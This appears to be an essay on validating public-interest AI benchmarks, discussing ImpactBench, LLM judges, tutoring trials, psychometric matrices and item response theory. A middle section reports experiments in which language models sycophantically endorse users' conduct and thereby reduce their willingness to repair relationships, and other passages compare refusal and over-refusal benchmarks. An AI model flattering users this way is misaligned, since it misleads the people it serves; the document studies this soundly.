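Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that their metrics are behavioural proxies for human impact and do not measure outcomes. Passing a metric for supporting agency does not show that a model makes anyone more autonomous, less dependent, healthier or better at learning. They call connecting the scores to real outcomes "the essential next step". They also warn that a failure rate does not show how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to make the models fail.

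These statements deserve credit, and they rebut the charge that ImpactBench claims to have measured effects on people. The public display of the results is less careful. Its "AI Nutrition Label" gives each model a letter grade under headings such as "Promotes Learning & Skill Development", where GPT-5.6 Luna received an F and Claude Sonnet 5 a D−. The F summarises how Luna behaved towards simulated users, who could not learn, but a parent could easily take it to mean that children learn little from Luna. A heading such as "Shows behaviours thought to help learning" would be clumsier but closer to the evidence.

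### How the Flourishing AI Benchmark chose its dimensions

ImpactBench collects proposals from many people and organises them afterwards. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) starts with a theory of what is good for people. Gloo, a technology company that works with churches, led the paper's Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores models on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith.

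All of these dimensions except faith come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He looked for things that nearly everyone wants and that people value for their own sake. Character, relationships, happiness, meaning and health meet both conditions. He includes financial stability in a longer version of the list because it helps people keep the other five, though it is not an end in itself.

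Hilliard and colleagues added faith for a different reason. They cite a finding by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, that people with a religious faith and ties to an active church tend to flourish more in other ways. VanderWeele had treated religious community as a pathway to flourishing, along with family, work and education, rather than as a component of it. If correlating with flourishing were enough to make something a component, marriage and education would also qualify, since both are associated with higher life satisfaction in the large international study that Hilliard and colleagues cite. Their better argument is that for many believers, communion with God is part of what it means to flourish. That makes faith an end in itself for them, though it is not an end shared by nearly everyone.

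The choice of dimensions affects the results. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores (the seventh root of their product), so one low score pulls the total down sharply. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 28 models tested, scored 43 on faith and between 66 and 88 on everything else, for a total of 72. Without faith, its total would have been 78.

VanderWeele's criteria are a sound way to choose ends, because designers can check them by finding out what people want. They don't show which chatbot answers bring those ends about, and the benchmark relies on much weaker material to decide that. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of its 1,229 questions mainly reflects what was available in existing datasets. Most of the questions have fixed answers, and those for health come from tests of anatomy, medicine and nutrition. A model needs some of this knowledge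 to give good advice, but answering anatomy questions correctly doesn't in itself make users healthier.

LLM judges act as experts in each dimension to score answers to open questions, such as how to tell whether one is becoming isolated. They apply a rubric of 25 yes-or-no questions, including whether the response is actionable. Hilliard and colleagues had not yet compared these judges with human experts. For character, models averaged 87 on the open questions and 32 on the fixed-answer questions, which came from a test of moral judgement. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty or measure different things.

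ImpactBench has since adapted the Flourishing AI Benchmark into 30 of its own metrics, which test the behaviours over several turns of conversation instead of with single questions. But longer conversations with simulated users still can't show whether people flourish when they follow a model's advice. Hilliard and colleagues note that finding this out would require a longitudinal study, which follows the same people over time.

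## Whether the rewarded behaviour benefits people

A study that followed people for years could show whether those who use a model flourish, but not which of the model's behaviours helped them. Each metric rewards one behaviour, so designers need outcome evidence that this behaviour benefits people. ImpactBench's designers, who call their metrics proxies, have not yet collected such evidence.

### What each kind of evidence can show

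Suppose a metric rewards a tutor for giving a stuck student a hint rather than the answer. There are three ways researchers could look for evidence of whether this benefits students.

The easiest test is to check whether students who receive more hints get better marks later. This would only show a correlation, because the students who receive more hints may differ in other ways. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study with this problem. A school district in Arizona gave 6,000 middle schoolers access to Goblins, an AI tutor for maths practice. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all, but the regular users may just have been more motivated.

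Comparing models instead of students doesn't remove the difficulty. People might learn more from models with high hint scores because those models are newer and make fewer mistakes. ImpactBench also tested only ten models, so a correlation would have to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Researchers could instead randomly assign students to use the tutor or to have ordinary lessons. Motivation should then be about equal in the two groups, so a difference in marks is good evidence that the tutor had an effect. But besides hints, the tutor brings extra practice, instant feedback and a break from routine. Students would gain 0.26 standard deviations if hints raised marks by 0.06 and everything else raised them by 0.20, or if hints lowered marks by 0.06 and everything else raised them by 0.32. The trial therefore can't show whether the hints help or harm.

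To isolate the effect of hints, researchers have to randomly assign students to two versions of the same tutor, one that gives hints and one that gives answers. Practice, feedback and novelty are then the same for both groups, so they can't explain a difference in results. The randomized tests of matching instruction to learning styles used this design, so they bear directly on a metric that rewards matching.

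An experiment on the behaviour itself is therefore the best evidence for a metric. A correlation is weaker evidence, but it concerns the right behaviour and can help researchers decide what to test. A trial of a whole tutor provides the least evidence about any one metric, although it is the best guide for a school deciding whether to adopt that tutor.

### AI judges and children's learning

Designers usually check an LLM judge by comparing it with human experts. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) also compared AI judges' ratings with what children learned. Its data come from a National Center for Teacher Effectiveness study of about 350 fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics teachers in four US school districts over three years. Trained experts rated videos of the teachers' lessons with two established rubrics, one for the quality of the mathematics teaching and one for general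 qualities such as behaviour management.

The data also include a "value-added" score for each teacher, which compares the progress the teacher's students made over a year with the progress predicted by their earlier marks and circumstances. Education researchers widely regard it as the best statistical estimate of a teacher's effect on achievement.

Hardy and Kim gave parts of the lesson transcripts to 16 language models and asked them to rate seven aspects of teaching, such as how well the teacher dealt with students' errors. They then took the lessons in pairs and checked whether each model put a pair in the same order as the experts did, and in the same order as the value-added scores. Kendall's tau summarises the agreement. Leaving ties aside,

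τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A judge that orders 55 of 100 pairs correctly has a tau of 0.10, and one that orders them at random has a tau of about 0. A judge with a negative tau tends to give higher rankings to the lessons of teachers whose students learned less.

The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the experts' ratings. Their ratings of different aspects of teaching also rose and fell together more than the experts' did, as if the models relied on one general impression of a good lesson. Models that agreed more with the experts were not correspondingly better at identifying the teachers whose students learned more, and many were worse. The models' ratings were often negatively related to students' gains.

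Combining models didn't help. Hardy and Kim tried giving more weight to models that did well on a benchmark of teaching knowledge, and keeping only the ratings on which three models agreed. Both methods often made the ratings track learning less well, especially for correcting errors and managing behaviour. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than their ordinary counterparts. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in error, so a designer could not expect to fix the problem by trying a few more models or prompts.

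Ratings from some smaller or older models tracked learning slightly better, even though they agreed less with the experts' ratings. This seems to have been luck, since the ratings apparently depended on superficial features of the transcript that coincided with higher gains rather than on the rubric.

The study has several limits. Value-added scores are noisy, and they describe a year of teaching, while each model read only part of one lesson. Unlike the models, the experts saw the video. Even trained experts often disagree. The lessons all come from one subject and two grades in one country. The models, including DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge better.

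The results are also correlations. Teachers may spend more time correcting errors in classes that are struggling for reasons the value-added score misses, which could make a helpful practice look harmful. Hardy and Kim's conclusions held up when they adjusted for possible confounding, but adjustment is no substitute for random assignment. The study is therefore weak evidence against any particular teaching practice, and it concerns human teachers rather than AI tutors. It is much stronger evidence against assuming that a judge who rates like an expert will identify the teaching that helps children learn most.

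### Agreeing too readily with users

Researchers have run experiments on people for some behaviours that public-interest benchmarks might score, including sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

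A benchmark could rank the 11 models on these measurements alone. Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the behaviour affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict that the forum had judged, then read either a reply that endorsed their conduct or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. Everyone then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table gives the effect of sycophancy on these ratings, which ran from 1 to 7.

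| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Sycophancy made people less willing to repair the relationship in all three experiments, by 28%, 21% and 10%. A warm tone made no significant difference to either rating, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI. Metrics that rewarded a neutral tone or a clear AI label would probably not reduce this harm.

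Participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic models more. They also considered the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. A designer who validated metrics by asking users which replies they preferred would have rewarded sycophancy.

The experiments measured people's stated intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they apologised. The effect on willingness to repair was much smaller in the live chats, which are closest to ordinary use. Nobody had established who was at fault in those chats, so some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. Because everyone received either sycophantic or non-sycophantic advice, the results can't show how much of the gap comes from sycophantic replies discouraging repair and how much from the other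 replies encouraging it. This last limitation matters less for a benchmark, which only has to compare models.

It is unclear which part of the sycophantic behaviour does the damage. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. People might have become less willing to apologise because the model approved of them, or because it didn't make them think about the other side. If the second explanation is right, a metric should reward models for raising the other person's perspective, since withholding approval alone would not help. Researchers could test this by varying approval and perspective separately. Until they do, the evidence supports penalising the combination of approval and neglect of the other side better than it supports penalising approval alone.

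### Giving answers instead of hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a field experiment that compared giving answers with giving hints among nearly a thousand high school maths students. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others practised with GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions meant to protect learning by guiding students instead of solving problems for them. A third group had no AI. The researchers later tested all three groups without AI.

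During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. On the later test, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this loss. Bastani and colleagues attribute the lower scores to students using GPT Base as a "crutch" and not learning to solve the problems themselves.

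The conclusion here depends on which outcome is measured. If the researchers had looked only at practice grades, both tutors would have looked like large improvements. A metric of how well a tutor helps students learn needs results from a test that students take without the tutor, preferably some time later.

The experiment is good evidence for a metric that penalises a tutor for handing over answers during practice, but weaker evidence for one that rewards hints. GPT Tutor's students avoided most of the harm, but the results don't show that they learned more than students with no AI. The two tutors also probably differed in more than their treatment of answers. GPT Tutor raised practice grades by more than twice as much as the tutor that supplied answers. Withholding answers is unlikely to explain that gap, so GPT Tutor's help was presumably better in other ways, such as accuracy. A stricter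 test would give both tutors the same information and change only whether they reveal the solution.

This experiment does not show that a tutor should always make students work alone before it helps them. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested such a rule with 334 university students preparing for an exam with money at stake. One group had only the textbook material, another could use an AI tutor at any time, and a third could use it only after an initial period of independent reading. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations overall, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first.

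A metric that rewarded tutors for insisting on independent reading would have favoured the worse arrangement in this experiment, even though the rule sounds like the safeguards that worked for Bastani and colleagues. The two results are compatible because solving a practice problem for a student removes the work they were supposed to learn from, while explaining a confusing paragraph may make it easier to keep reading. But nobody could have been confident of that distinction before running the experiments.

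### Trials of whole tutors

Three large trials from 2026 reached very different results. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial in which teachers in Sierra Leone built half of their weekly maths lessons around Google's Gemini for eight weeks. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) spent two years studying remedial maths sessions in Tennessee, where randomly chosen grades practised on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned instructors at the University of Maryland to add an AI study assistant to their courses or teach without it.

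| Trial | Participants | How the tutor handled answers | Use | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI, Sierra Leone | 1,763 students in 48 classrooms | Mostly asked guiding questions | 69% of students reached 12 hours | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Students in 18 middle schools | Withheld them | Median student messaged it on a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
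| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | 2,379 students, 30 instructors | Gave them by default | About 15% of students ever used it | −0.37 (sections of the same course) |

The table is very weak evidence that hints work better than answers. The two tutors that withheld answers produced gains and the one that supplied them produced a loss, but the trials differed in many other ways.

In Sierra Leone, teachers set the objectives, wrote the opening prompts, put students in pairs and led a class discussion afterwards. Google and Fab AI write that the intervention "is not a technological fix" and that the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's. The effect is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Students with higher starting scores gained more, by about 0.2 for each standard deviation. On that estimate, a student who started one standard deviation below average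 would gain only about 0.06, about the same as the remedial students in Tennessee.

Khanmigo also withheld answers, but the trial is a poor test of its hints because students seldom asked for them. Students messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI, so the practice exercises could account for all of them.

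Low use makes the Maryland result puzzling too. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that a tool that few students opened should have had little effect. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the usual level. If the loss fell only on the 15% who used the assistant, they would have lost about 1.9 standard deviations on average, which is hard to believe. Adding the assistant might have changed how instructors taught, or how students behaved even if they didn't use it. With only 30 instructors, chance differences in teaching or grading could also have contributed. Either way, the result provides little evidence about the effect of giving answers. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in the mode that guides students instead, which is far too few for a comparison.

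*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI tools improved learning, so the Maryland loss doesn't show that AI tutors fail at universities. Instructors built their own tools, which ranged from syllabus and deadline guides to practice tutors that withheld final answers. The result covers all these tools together, so it can't be credited to any one design.

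A school in Sierra Leone or a university in Maryland has good reason to study the trial closest to its own circumstances. But a benchmark designer can't use any of these trials to validate a metric on hints, because assignment to the tutor changed many things about the lessons at once. Google and Fab AI plan to link specific tutoring moves to learning in future trials. That would be useful, but the link will only be a correlation unless they also randomize the moves. Students who often get stuck receive more hints, so receiving more hints could be correlated with lower marks even if every hint helped.

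A benchmark can score tutors on what people learn from them instead of on individual behaviours. *StudentBench* (2026) did this for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. Such a score doesn't require a theory about hints or learning styles, but developers can't use it to identify which behaviour to change.

### Testing many behaviours at once

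Running a separate experiment for every metric would be very expensive. An experiment needs about 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations. ImpactBench has 809 metrics, so testing each one separately would take more than 600,000 participants.

A factorial experiment needs fewer participants than separate experiments because it tests several behaviours on the same people. For each student, the software randomly and independently sets whether the tutor gives hints or answers, whether it asks for explanations, and whether it ends with a summary. This produces eight versions of the tutor. To find the effect of hints, researchers compare everyone who received hints with everyone who received answers, since the other behaviours are balanced across the two groups. Each of the three comparisons uses all 780 students.

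Oreopoulos and Low describe a small companion experiment in the same Tennessee district that varied whether students had access to an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. AI help made students more likely to get the next question right. On a short test a week later, the effects were positive but small and imprecisely estimated.

Factorial experiments work best when the effect of one behaviour doesn't depend much on the others. If hints help only when the tutor also asks for an explanation, the average effect of hints will be smaller than the effect for tutors that do both. If the effect of hints differs by 0.2 standard deviations depending on whether the tutor asks for explanations, researchers need roughly 3,100 students to detect that difference, about four times as many as they need to detect an average effect of the same size.

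## Whether benchmarks agree and differ where theory says they should

Experiments on people are the best test of a metric, but designers can run a much easier test on the scores they already have. If two benchmarks measure support for autonomy, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and scores on a benchmark of warmth should agree less with either. Cronbach and Meehl looked for the same convergent and discriminant evidence in their anxiety example. This evidence helps show what a score measures, but it doesn't show whether anyone benefits.

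Scores can also agree because researchers obtained them in the same way. Someone who tends to tick "agree" will score high on both an anxiety questionnaire and an ambition questionnaire if agreeing raises the score on each. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

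### A matrix for autonomy and warmth

Suppose designers have an LLM judge score 60 models on support for autonomy and on warmth, and human raters score the same conversations on both. Each score depends partly on the construct, partly on the habits of the judge or the raters, and partly on chance. With all the quantities standardised,

score = c × construct + m × method + error

Suppose also that autonomy and warmth correlate at 0.25 across models, and that the judge's habits have nothing to do with the raters'. The expected correlations are then:

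- same construct, different methods: c²
- different constructs, same method: 0.25c² + m²
- different constructs, different methods: 0.25c²

Reliability is c² + m², because the method's habits are as repeatable as the construct. If the construct matters more (c = 0.8, m = 0.4), the matrix looks like this, with reliabilities in brackets:

| | Autonomy, judge | Warmth, judge | Autonomy, people | Warmth, people |
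|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, judge | (0.80) | | | |
| Warmth, judge | 0.32 | (0.80) | | |
| Autonomy, people | 0.64 | 0.16 | (0.80) | |
| Warmth, people | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.32 | (0.80) |

The judge and the raters agree well on each construct (a correlation of 0.64). The correlation between autonomy and warmth is lower, even when the same judge scores both (0.32). This supports reading the scores as measures of autonomy and warmth.

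If the method matters more (c = 0.4, m = 0.8), the matrix changes:

| | Autonomy, judge | Warmth, judge | Autonomy, people | Warmth, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, judge | (0.80) | | | |
| Warmth, judge | 0.68 | (0.80) | | |
| Autonomy, people | 0.16 | 0.04 | (0.80) | |
| Warmth, people | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.68 | (0.80) |

Now the judge's autonomy scores agree closely with its own warmth scores (0.68) and hardly at all with people's autonomy scores (0.16). The judge might be rating long, polite replies highly whichever rubric it uses. Hardy and Kim found a milder version of this when language models rated teaching. The reliabilities are 0.80 in both matrices, so a designer could not tell the matrices apart just by repeating the scoring.

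The matrix can't expose an error that both methods share. If the judge and the raters both mistake flattery for warmth, they will agree. Here they also read the same conversations, so anything odd about a simulated user affects both sets of scores. Asking real users whether the model left a decision to them would be a more independent method.

A table of correlations between measures can reveal what psychologists call the "jingle" and "jangle" fallacies. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they have the same name, and a low correlation between them suggests this error. The jangle fallacy is assuming that two measures capture different things because their names differ, and a very high correlation suggests this one. What counts as very high depends on the measures' reliability. If their errors are independent, two scores with reliabilities of 0.80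 can't be expected to correlate above 0.80, so a correlation of 0.75 between "autonomy" and "warmth" would mean that the two are almost indistinguishable.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for these patterns in 56 existing benchmarks. They could not fill in a complete matrix because nobody had designed the benchmarks to test every concept by every method, so they labelled each benchmark with the concept its designers said it measured. Of the 56, 17 covered four capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. They ran 53 models from 31 model families on up to 1,000 questions per benchmark.

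They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the middling ones, and four on which the rankings depended on how models formatted their answers. The instructions for bAbI, one of the latter, were to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers. On those questions, 47 of the models scored zero.

For the remaining 48, the researchers compared rankings of the models using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Rankings were fairly consistent across capability benchmarks with the same label, but often not across safety benchmarks with the same label. For bias, refusal and safety detection (recognising unsafe content), many correlations were close to zero or negative, so a good result on one bias benchmark is a poor guide to the result on another. On average, the correlation between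 benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety concepts.

This looks like a jingle, but it doesn't necessarily mean that any of the benchmarks is bad. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up five signs that don't have to correlate. In Borsboom's terms the score is an index, and "bias" may be one too. If so, it would be a mistake to treat one component of bias as a substitute for the rest.

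The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Excluding summarization, which was distinct, pairs of benchmarks with different capability labels agreed as well on average as pairs with the same label. So "reasoning" and "knowledge" may be a jangle (two names for the same thing), at least for these models.

Some safety benchmarks also seem to measure capability. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% CI 0.07 to 0.23). In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. This matters because, of the bias results in the sample of benchmarks, OpenAI reported only BBQ accuracy for GPT-5, and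 Anthropic reported only BBQ accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The methods also mattered. Several benchmarks score gender bias and racial bias separately. A benchmark's gender score agreed much better with its own race score than with other benchmarks' gender scores, by 0.72 on average. This is the pattern in the second matrix. If gender bias and racial bias were distinct constructs, the gender scores should have agreed best with each other.

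Desai and colleagues also report that sharing an LLM judge predicted agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a concept did. This evidence is limited because the comparison covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal, but only refusal benchmarks used a judge. The one refusal benchmark that used multiple choice instead grouped with the other multiple-choice tests. That fits the researchers' explanation, but a single benchmark can't do much to separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the topic.

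### Using every answer instead of one total

A ranking reduces each model's performance on a benchmark to one number. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, uses the answer to every question. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, on the same scale. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. Software estimates the abilities and difficulties together from the table of right and wrong answers. Some questions separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others, so a common extension multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty (θ − b) by the question's "discrimination". *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023)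 recommends the theory partly because it allows researchers to compare models that answered different questions. This works only if the difficulties of those questions are on a common scale.

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes sets of items that test dispositions rather than ability, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer under social pressure. For a metric on autonomy, θ would be the model's tendency to leave decisions to the user, and b would be how difficult a scenario makes it to do so. A scenario where the user begs for a verdict would be harder than one where the user asks for the pros and cons.

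Desai and colleagues used the simplest version to check whether pairs of benchmarks measure the same thing. For each pair, they hid 20% of the answers and predicted them twice, once giving each model a single ability for both benchmarks and once giving it a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities don't improve the predictions, a single ability is enough to describe both benchmarks. The table gives the average improvement, using the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring.

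| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two on knowledge | 0.002 |
| Two on reasoning | 0.016 |
| One on knowledge, one on reasoning | 0.011 |
| Two on the same capability (all capabilities) | 0.012 |
| Two on the same safety concept (all safety concepts) | 0.032 |
| Two on refusal | 0.021 |
| Two on over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

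The results mostly match the rankings. Treating two benchmarks as measuring separate abilities helps little when one tests reasoning and the other tests knowledge, and helps more when both test the same safety concept.

Benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) are the clearest case of benchmarks that differ as their designers intended. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so scores on the two are negatively correlated (−0.42). But this doesn't establish that the benchmarks measure two separate traits. A single underlying readiness to refuse could raise one score and lower the other. The single-ability version can't represent scores that move in opposite directions, so allowing separate abilities could produce a large gain even if there is only one trait.

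The item-level results sometimes contradict the rankings. CALM, a bias benchmark, ranks models similarly to a test of matching database records (0.57), yet modeling separate abilities improves the predictions for that pair by 0.063. Total scores on two benchmarks can rise together even when the answers follow different patterns. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends a related technique, item factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Designers can then check whether the groups reflect the intended capability or something irrelevant, such as formatting.

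### When larger models do better at everything

Reasoning and knowledge could be different abilities and still be hard to tell apart in these data. Among children of all ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase as children grow. Larger language models likewise tend to do better on most benchmarks. If two benchmarks each correlate 0.8 with model size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate 0.64 with each other. The correlation that remains after allowing for size s is

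r₁₂.ₛ = (r₁₂ − r₁ₛr₂ₛ) / √((1 − r₁ₛ²)(1 − r₂ₛ²))

If the two benchmarks correlated at 0.70, the adjusted correlation would be only 0.17 (0.06 / 0.36). Desai and colleagues did not make this adjustment and list it as future work.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, deals with model size more directly. Psychologists usually look for abilities behind a set of scores with a latent factor model, which explains correlations between tests by a few unobserved traits. When Kearns applied one to results from a public leaderboard of open models, the main "capability" it extracted was largely a proxy for size. Computer scientists have instead used scaling laws, which predict performance from size but don't account for measurement error in the benchmarks.

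Kearns's "structured capabilities model" combines the factor model and the scaling-law approach. An AI model's size influences its capabilities, which influence its benchmark scores, with some error. This is better than subtracting the effect of size, because training a larger model can give it real ability that a benchmark should detect. The combined model fitted the data better than the factor model on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant size factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

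Public-interest benchmarks have the same problem, because a larger model may do better on metrics of autonomy, warmth and privacy simply by being better at following instructions in general. Designers who want to apply Kearns's method will need a measure of model size or training effort, which companies often don't publish for proprietary models.

### ImpactBench's ten models

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ranked their ten models on each of ImpactBench's source benchmarks and compared each ranking with the ranking on all the others. The median correlation was 0.73 for positive metrics, with a range of −0.57 to 0.98 across 26 benchmarks, and 0.80 for negative metrics. The overall rankings on positive and negative metrics correlated at 0.94.

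A correlation from ten models is very imprecise. The usual approximation converts it to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

With ten models, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.93 (Fisher's z = 0.93, standard error 0.38). The median benchmark might therefore be almost interchangeable with the rest or barely related to them. With the 53 models that Desai and colleagues tested, the interval would be 0.57 to 0.84.

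The same caution applies to the lowest correlation, −0.57, which is for a benchmark on financial advice and has an interval of −0.88 to 0.09. The two top-scoring models on that benchmark passed 34 of 54 conversations, five more than GPT-5.6 Terra, the model that came first overall.

Even a precise figure would be hard to interpret, because nobody predicted what it should be. The source benchmarks include tests of creativity, legal help and emotional dependence. A figure of 0.73 is encouraging convergent evidence if they all measure a general tendency to treat users well, but it suggests that they don't differ enough if they measure distinct constructs.

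The correlations also can't separate the effects of the constructs from those of the method, because they are all same-method correlations. One language model played the user in every conversation, and another, GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also one of the ten models under test, judged them all. The external experts read conversations from only three models for each metric, too few for a useful correlation with the judge's rankings.

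The 0.94 is more informative because its interval is 0.76 to 0.99. It also rules out a judge that simply over-detects behaviours in some models, since that would raise those models' positive scores and lower their negative ones, pushing the two rankings apart. The agreement could still reflect general capability, a real tendency of some models to behave well, or a judge that favours some models' replies in both kinds of verdict.

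### Whether methods made for people apply to models

Researchers developed psychometric methods to study differences between people, whom they can sample in large numbers from a known population. In *Position*, a paper calling for tests made specifically for AI, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that these methods don't automatically transfer to AI. It is unclear what the population of language models is or what a representative sample would be. A public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from a few base models. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) adds that evidence that seems independent can be dependent because of shared training data or ancestry.

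ImpactBench's ten models come from seven developers. If models from the same developer behaved identically, the sample would contain only seven independent observations, and the interval around 0.73 would widen to −0.05 to 0.96.

A correlation also depends on which models researchers include. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that tests correlate when their items vary enough in difficulty to spread out the scores of the population taking them. If researchers dropped the weaker models and thereby halved the spread of scores on one benchmark, a correlation of 0.73 would fall to about 0.47, even though neither benchmark had changed.

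Benchmarks may also lack measurement invariance, which requires that test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of scores whatever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on law would raise its total without making it more intelligent in general, so two models with the same total can differ in general intelligence.

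These objections are strongest against giving models human IQ or personality tests, which most public-interest metrics don't do. A metric of whether models leave decisions to the user measures observable behavior and doesn't assume that models resemble people. Sühr and colleagues still recommend using psychometrics, including networks of predictions and factor analysis, for constructs designed for AI.

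Researchers can also partly manage sampling problems. Desai and colleagues treated related models as clusters when calculating intervals. They also repeated the analysis separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. Eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The ninth was in the same direction but was no longer statistically clear.

Researchers can best answer this objection by experimenting on models in ways they can't on people. They can instruct or train a model to be warmer, leave everything else as it was, and run the original and the warmer version through the benchmark. The warmth score should rise and the autonomy score should stay about the same. This experiment doesn't require a population of models, and it tests Borsboom's condition that changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. An instruction to be warmer may alter other behaviour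 too, so the researchers would have to check for other changes.

### How a learning-style metric could pass

Suppose designers ran all these tests on the learning-style metric with 60 AI tutors. The LLM judge and human raters would probably agree about which tutors match their teaching to students' styles. Say their matching scores correlate at 0.85, while matching and warmth correlate at only 0.10. In a multitrait-multimethod matrix, these results would look better than the autonomy scores did.

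An item response model could fit the metric equally well. A student who says she is a visual learner would be an easy item, and one who only mentions enjoying maps would be a hard one. An experiment would also support the metric, because a tutor told to adapt to learning styles would score higher on matching and about the same on warmth. Another benchmark with a similar rubric, such as the one Liu and colleagues used for PACE, would probably rank the tutors in much the same order.

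These results would be good evidence that the score measures a tutor's tendency to match. Evidence that the questionnaires measure students' styles is more mixed. An analysis of VARK that allowed for method effects gave preliminary support for its four preferences, but a comparison of two other inventories did not find the structure their designers expected.

The metric might also appear to measure good teaching, because larger models may be better both at picking up a student's stated preference and at explaining mathematics correctly. If matching and correct explanation each correlate 0.7 with model size and are not otherwise linked, they will correlate 0.49 with each other. A designer could easily mistake that correlation for convergent evidence that matching belongs in a score for teaching quality. Adjusting for model size would remove the correlation, but the metric would still lack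 evidence from student outcomes.

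## What happens when models are trained on the score

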